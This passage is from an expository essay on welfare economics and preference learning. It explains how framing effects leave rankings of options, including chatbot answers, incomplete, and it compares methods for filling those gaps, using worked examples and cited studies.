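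Another of Petersen's limits does not carry over to frames, because it assumes that if x is comparable to y and y to z, then x is comparable to z. In the four-answer example, giving no answer is comparable to both A and B, since it is worse than each under every frame, but A and B are not comparable to each other.

Wentworth objects that the agent in effect completes its preferences at the outset, because once it has picked a plan, it acts as if it preferred that plan's outcome. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't choose between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. This distinction matters when learning a chatbot's values from its behavior. If the chatbot always refuses A⁻ after giving up A, an observer who sees only the second choice will record a preference for B over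 A⁻, even though the frames don't agree that B is better.

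## What is lost when too few options can be ranked

A status quo or a record of past offers can help a system act sensibly on an incomplete ranking, but neither completes the ranking. How much is lost depends on how many options cannot be ruled out.

### Two measures of coarseness

Completeness is the share of pairs that a ranking puts in order. Ten options form 45 pairs, so a ranking that orders 36 of those pairs is 80% complete. A second measure is the number of undominated options on a menu. It is 1 if a single option dominates all the others, and equals the size of the menu if no option dominates any other.

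A more complete ranking can leave more undominated options, because some missing comparisons affect more menus than others. Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, give an example with four options, ranked x, y, z, a from best to worst. If only the ranking of x over y is missing, y becomes undominated on all four menus that contain both. If the rankings of y over a and z over a are missing instead, a becomes undominated on only three menus, because x still dominates it wherever x is available. The second ranking therefore narrows the choice more, even though it orders only four of the six pairs and the first orders five.

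### When the frames are unrelated

Suppose each frame ranks the options in an independent random order. For any two options, the one ranked higher by the first frame has a 50% chance of being ranked higher by each of the others, so the expected share of pairs that all k frames rank the same way is (1/2)^(k−1).

To count the undominated options under two frames, list them from best to worst by frame 1. No option can dominate one that is above it on this list. The option in position i is therefore undominated if frame 2 ranks it above all the options before it, which has a probability of 1/i. With 100 options the expected number is

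$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{100} \approx 5.2$$

With three frames, the option in position i is undominated if no option ahead of it ranks higher in both frames 2 and 3. By the same reasoning, an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i of the first i options are undominated when compared by those two frames, so the probability for each is that sum divided by i. Adding these probabilities for all 100 positions gives an average of about 14.3 undominated options.

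| Unrelated frames | Agreed pairs | Undominated options out of 100 | Their average position in any one frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 5 | 19th |
| 3 | 1/4 | 14 | 30th |
| 5 | 1/16 | 44 | 41st |

Two unrelated frames rank half the pairs in opposite orders but still eliminate about 95 of the 100 options. Five such frames eliminate only 56, and the options that remain are, on average, not much better than one picked at random, which would rank about 50th.

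If frame 2 exactly reverses frame 1's ranking, the result is even worse than with unrelated frames, because no pair of options is ranked the same way in both and all 100 options are undominated.

### Why related frames do better

Some comparisons usually have the same result in every frame, because a much better option tends to win however it is presented. Suppose an option's score in each frame is its quality plus a separate, random framing effect. Let q be A's advantage over B in quality, and f_d the advantage that frame d gives A. Then A wins in every frame if q + f_d is positive for every d.

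If quality and framing effects have the same distribution, then −q and the k framing advantages are k + 1 independent draws from one distribution. A wins in every frame when −q is the smallest draw, which has probability 1/(k + 1). The probability that B wins in every frame is also 1/(k + 1), so the share of agreed pairs is 2/(k + 1). The last column of the table is for normal distributions, with framing effects that vary half as much as quality.

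| Frames | Unrelated | Framing varies as much as quality | Framing varies half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 69% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 58% |

Adding frames always costs agreed pairs, but far fewer if the frames share a strong common element.

### How coarse such rankings are in practice

Bouacida and Martin used two existing datasets to measure how complete the ranking P* is. In P*, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They also required that the person choose x at least once when y is available, so that untested pairs don't count as ranked.

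The first dataset comes from a laboratory experiment by Manzini and Mariotti in which 102 students chose between plans that paid €48 in installments, for example in rising or falling amounts. The plans came in two sets of four, and the students chose from every possible menu within each set. The second dataset contains ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 single-person households. About half the students and all the households made choices that no single ranking could explain, and the results below cover only these inconsistent choosers.

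| | Payment plans | Groceries |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent choosers | 54 of 102 | 1,193 of 1,193 |
| Share of pairs that P* ranks | 80% | 99.2% |
| Undominated options per menu | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Selten's index | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Highest possible index | 0.58 | 0.96 |

Selten's index is the share of choices a theory predicts correctly minus the share of options it allows. P* never contradicts the choices it comes from, so here the first term is always 1 and the index measures only how far P* narrows each menu.

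For comparison, a student who picked at random from every menu would have only a third of the pairs ranked. An earlier version of *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* similarly reports that P* gives no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of choice but makes tight predictions for most patterns people actually produce.

Some students' rankings were much coarser than the average. Just over half of the inconsistent students had only one of their 12 pairs unranked, but 9% had six or more unranked. Almost all the variation in the index among students came from how many pairs conflicted and whether the options in those pairs were among the student's best.

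The grocery figure is less impressive than it looks, because two baskets conflict only if the household bought each one when it could have afforded the other. Buying an expensive basket one month and a cheap one in a month with less to spend is not a conflict. Annotators have no budget, and both answers are available every time they compare a pair. The grocery data also don't include a choice from every menu, so P* can contain a cycle, and it did for 19% of households.

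Neither dataset comes from a study that deliberately varied the frame. Bouacida and Martin warn that P* could be less informative where framing is "more actively manipulated", and a developer manipulates framing in this way to find disputed comparisons.

Caliari's later paper, *Behavioural welfare analysis and revealed preference*, raises further doubts about how well these figures carry over to AI outputs. It points out that existing methods either assume a particular model of choice or produce rankings that get coarser as the dataset grows. The students chose from each menu once, but a developer may collect many labels for each pair. Any one of those labels could remove a ranking from P* unless the developer counts only the majority verdict in each frame.

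The other, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), is a laboratory experiment on choices without risk, in which people could select several options from a menu. Stable preferences that allowed for ties and gaps explained the choices of nearly 60% of participants, and about 80% of the recovered preferences included ties. If many disputed pairs of AI answers are ties too, little is lost by leaving them unranked, but forced choices between two answers don't show which pairs are ties.

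Order swaps give a rough idea of how complete AI judges' rankings are. The four judges that Awuni and colleagues tested were consistent on 45% of pairs, which is lower than the agreement expected between two unrelated frames. In *PARIKSHA*, both people and an AI evaluator were consistent on over 90%. Both studies' figures cover only one kind of frame, and neither study counted undominated answers.

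### What a developer loses

The comparisons left unranked are often those where the developer most needed guidance. Annotators will probably prefer a correct answer to a wrong one in every frame. They are more likely to reverse their preference between frames when one answer is more cautious and the other more useful, a trade-off the chatbot will face constantly.

Keeping only the pairs where the choice is the same under every frame also skews the training data toward clear pairs. Suppose a dataset has 500 clear pairs and 500 close ones, and the choice is the same under two frames for 90% of the clear pairs and 40% of the close ones. The filter keeps 450 clear pairs and 200 close ones, which raises the share of clear pairs from 50% to 69%.

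When several options are undominated, the system still has to pick one, but the ranking gives no reason to prefer any of them. With three unrelated frames and 100 answers, a random pick from the undominated answers would rank about 30th on average under any one frame. Someone who knew which frame to trust could pick the best answer.

Even when every frame agrees on which option is better, P* doesn't measure how much better it is. Suppose a larger model's answers beat a smaller model's in every frame but cost ten times as much to produce. The developer can't determine from P* alone whether the improvement is worth the money.

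### Excluding some frames

Each method of filling the gaps in the ranking adds an assumption. We can compare several methods on the earlier pair of answers, where annotators choose A 90% of the time when it comes first and 20% when it comes second.

With three unrelated frames, excluding one doubles the share of pairs that all the remaining frames rank the same way and cuts the number of undominated options from 14 to 5. If annotators turned out to misread the answers only when A came second, the developer could exclude that order and rank A above B.

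Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who get hurt because they look only to the left before stepping into the street, although they know that traffic comes from the right. To learn what these pedestrians prefer, an analyst should look at what they do when they notice the traffic. This approach assumes that the analyst can recognize confusion without relying on which option the person chose, and that the remaining choices are sound.

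Asking people whether a choice was a mistake doesn't reliably show whether it was. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes conflicting results from experiments in which people could revise choices that broke standard rules of rationality. Humphrey and Kruse found that participants often stood by their choices and considered them reasonable in context. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that many participants endorsed the rules and later changed their choices to fit them. Critics say Nielsen and Rehbeck's design may exaggerate how much authority people give the rules.

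Bernheim and Rangel also consider keeping coherent patterns of choice and ignoring isolated anomalies. They admit that any behavior is coherent if we look at a narrow enough part of it. In the example with A and B, the choices within each order are coherent, so we can't use coherence to decide which order to drop.

### Weighting frames by how often they occur

A developer could instead keep every frame and give more weight to the common ones. If ψ_d is the weight on frame d and u_d the reward that describes choices in it, the value of an option is

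$$w(x) = \sum_d \psi_d\, u_d(x)$$

Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, derive this formula from a different interpretation of the weights. They assume that a person's choices in one of the frames reveal their true preferences, and that the planner doesn't know which frame it is. Each frame's weight is the planner's probability that choices in that frame reveal the true preferences.

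Weighting frames by frequency assumes that more common frames are more likely to be right. This is hard to defend when the frame is the order in which two answers are shown, because the frequency of each order depends on the software that collects the labels.

The formula also requires gains in different frames to be comparable. Naik and Reck examine whether money could serve as the common unit. It can if there is a baseline situation in which the person is equally well off in every frame, and if a given sum of money adds the same amount to their welfare in every frame. Naik and Reck consider the problem very similar to comparing the welfare of different people, and they do not claim to have solved it.

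### Overruling as few choices as possible

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, find the complete ranking that comes closest to a person's choices. For each choice, they count how many available options a proposed ranking puts above the one chosen. These are the options that would have to swap places with it to make the choice fit the ranking. If f(S, a) is the share of the data in which the person faces menu S and chooses a, the best ranking ≻ minimizes

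$$\sum_{(S,a)} f(S,a)\;\big|\{x \in S : x \succ a\}\big|$$

The minimum is the swaps index, which measures how inconsistent the choices are. Choosing the worst of ten options adds nine swaps, while choosing the second best adds one.

One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows that this method can contradict P* as well as fill its gaps.

| Menu | Choice | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
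| {x, y} | x | 45% |
| {y, z} | y | 45% |
| {x, y, z} | y | 5% |
| {x, z} | z | 5% |

The ranking x, y, z requires one swap in each of the last two rows, for a total of 0.10. Every other ranking puts y above x or z above y and has a total of at least 0.45. The method therefore ranks x above z. But the person never chooses x when z is available, so P* ranks z above x. The method's ranking contradicts the only direct choice between x and z because the comparisons with y make up most of the data.

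Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method recovers a person's true ranking if, for any two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one from menus that contain both. Choices with independent random errors meet this condition, but choices by people who often overlook good options may not. Lu and Netzer extend the result to consumer spending and find that the condition holds for some models of behavior and fails for others.

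Framing effects can also violate it. When each menu is a pair, the method picks the ranking that overrules the fewest labels. For A and B alone, that ranking follows the majority of the pooled labels, which depends on the mix of frames, so the method recovers the better answer only if the developer happened to use the right mix. Apesteguia and Ballester do at least recommend more caution about the ranking when the index is high, and with an even mix it is 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a single pair.

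### Asking the question that reduces regret most

More comparisons can narrow the candidate reward set, but some affect the decision much more than others. Regan and Boutilier's use of minimax regret suggests choosing the comparison that would most reduce the system's largest possible regret.

Suppose again that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its scores for accuracy and warmth. The comparisons so far put the weight on accuracy, w, between 0.4 and 0.8, and the system has to give either (4,2), worth 2 + 2w, or (3,3), worth 3. The largest possible regret from giving (4,2) is 0.2, which occurs if w is 0.4. The largest from giving (3,3) is 0.6, which occurs if w is 0.8. Minimax regret therefore selects (4,2).

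| Next comparison | Divides the range at | Largest regret after the less helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| (2,4) or (4,1) | w = 0.6 | 0.2 |
| (3,3) or (4,2) | w = 0.5 | 0 |

The first comparison cuts the range of weights in half but might not reduce the regret. The second divides the range less evenly but settles the decision whichever answer people give.

Asking annotators more questions works if the system lacks information and their replies don't depend on the frame. If they choose (4,2) under one frame and (3,3) under the other, the new comparison is disputed and the largest regret stays at 0.2. The developer has paid for labels under every frame and learned only that this pair can't be ranked. Even when questions help, using regret to choose between them assumes that the candidate rewards share a common scale.

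### Falling back on a complete rule

A system can also use dominance where it applies and a complete rule for everything else. Naik and Reck recommend a rule for planners who can't settle on one set of weights for the frames but can rule out extreme ones. The planner computes each option's weighted average under every plausible set of weights, and picks the option whose lowest average is highest.

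In the earlier menu, B is worth 3.4 and 1.9 under the two frames, C is worth 1.6 and 3.1, and D is worth 2.0 under both. Ordinary maximin selects D, which isn't the best option under any weighting. A modest judgment about the weights is enough to avoid this. If the planner judges only that frame 1 deserves a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, the lowest weighted averages are 2.35 for B, 2.05 for C and 2.00 for D, so the rule selects B.

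The rule still needs a common scale for the frames, and someone has to defend 0.3 and 0.7.

### Choosing a policy without settling the dispute

Sometimes the same policy is best no matter which choices we trust. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, looked for such a policy in data on pension contributions at an American company. The company added 50 cents to every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of pay, and had to choose the contribution rate for employees who did nothing.

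Many employees stayed with the default, as though switching were very costly. For an employee on the median salary of $40,000, the estimated cost averaged $2,028. Some of this may be a real burden, such as the effort of comparing rates, and some may be a mistake, such as failing to notice the choice. Goldin and Reck use π for the share that is real. An employee's welfare is

$$u(x) - \pi\gamma \text{ if they switch to } x, \qquad u(d) \text{ if they keep the default } d$$

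where γ is the cost that would explain their behavior. Data on who switches can reveal γ but not π.

Among defaults from 0% to 15% of pay, 6% was best for every π from 0 to 1. The company could therefore choose 6% without deciding whether to treat passive employees as sensible or mistaken. This result depends heavily on the employer's contribution, which stops growing at 6%. Without that contribution, the best default would have moved towards the middle of the range of rates employees wanted.

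The agreement no longer holds once the company can also require every employee to choose a rate. This is the best policy if switching has no real cost, because everyone gets the rate they prefer, but the worst if the whole cost is real. At this company, requiring a choice is better than the 6% default when π is below 8%, or about $162 for the median employee.

Goldin and Reck suspect that the real cost is lower than $162, because that equals more than eight hours of an employee's time at $19 an hour, and the forms usually take less than an hour. But requiring a choice is also riskier. The next table gives the average loss compared with an ideal in which everyone gets their preferred rate for free.

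| Policy | Loss across all values of π | Average if every π is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 6% default | 0.4% to 0.5% of pay | 0.4% |
| Required choice | 0% to 4.4% of pay | 2.3% |

A company that wanted to limit its largest possible mistake would keep the 6% default, even if it thought requiring a choice was probably better. The case for requiring a choice weakens further if employees also make mistakes when they choose actively. In the model, if they save about 7% too little on average, requiring a choice is never the best policy.

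The company needed to find only the best policy, not rank all the others. Whether it could do so without judging π depended on which policies were available. A chatbot developer could face the same problem when choosing a default answer length. One default might be best on every view of why users leave the setting alone, but that could change if the developer could also require each user to choose a length.

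### The case for leaving options unranked

Bernheim and Rangel would follow people's choices where those choices give clear guidance and "live with whatever ambiguity remains". They argue that a more complete ranking needs a judgment that the choices don't support. For example, someone might choose x on the day but would have chosen y in advance. Some people trust the earlier choice because temptation had no part in it. Others trust the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. These views differ on which of the person's attitudes should count, and more data on the same choices won't settle the disagreement.

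A single number hides that judgment. A reward gap of 0.20 in A's favor looks like a measurement of people's preferences, even if it depends on the mix of frames. Leaving the pair unranked at least shows that something is left to decide.

Some decision will be made even when the ranking is incomplete. Naik and Reck note that dominance gives no guidance on many policy problems, much as few real reforms leave everybody better off. A chatbot has to respond to a user's question somehow, even if only by declining to answer. If a single reward is trained only on the agreed pairs, its ranking of the disputed pairs depends on how it happens to generalize. That is no less arbitrary than choosing weights for the frames, but it doesn't require anyone to justify the result.

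This reply gives a persuasive reason to adopt a complete rule when a system has to act, but it doesn't justify recording the rule's results as people's preferences. A developer can keep those results separate from preferences by publishing the agreed comparisons along with the rule for the others, and by marking the results that would change under different weights. For A and B, the developer would note that A wins only if the order with A first gets more than three sevenths of the weight, so a critic could dispute the weight without disputing the data.
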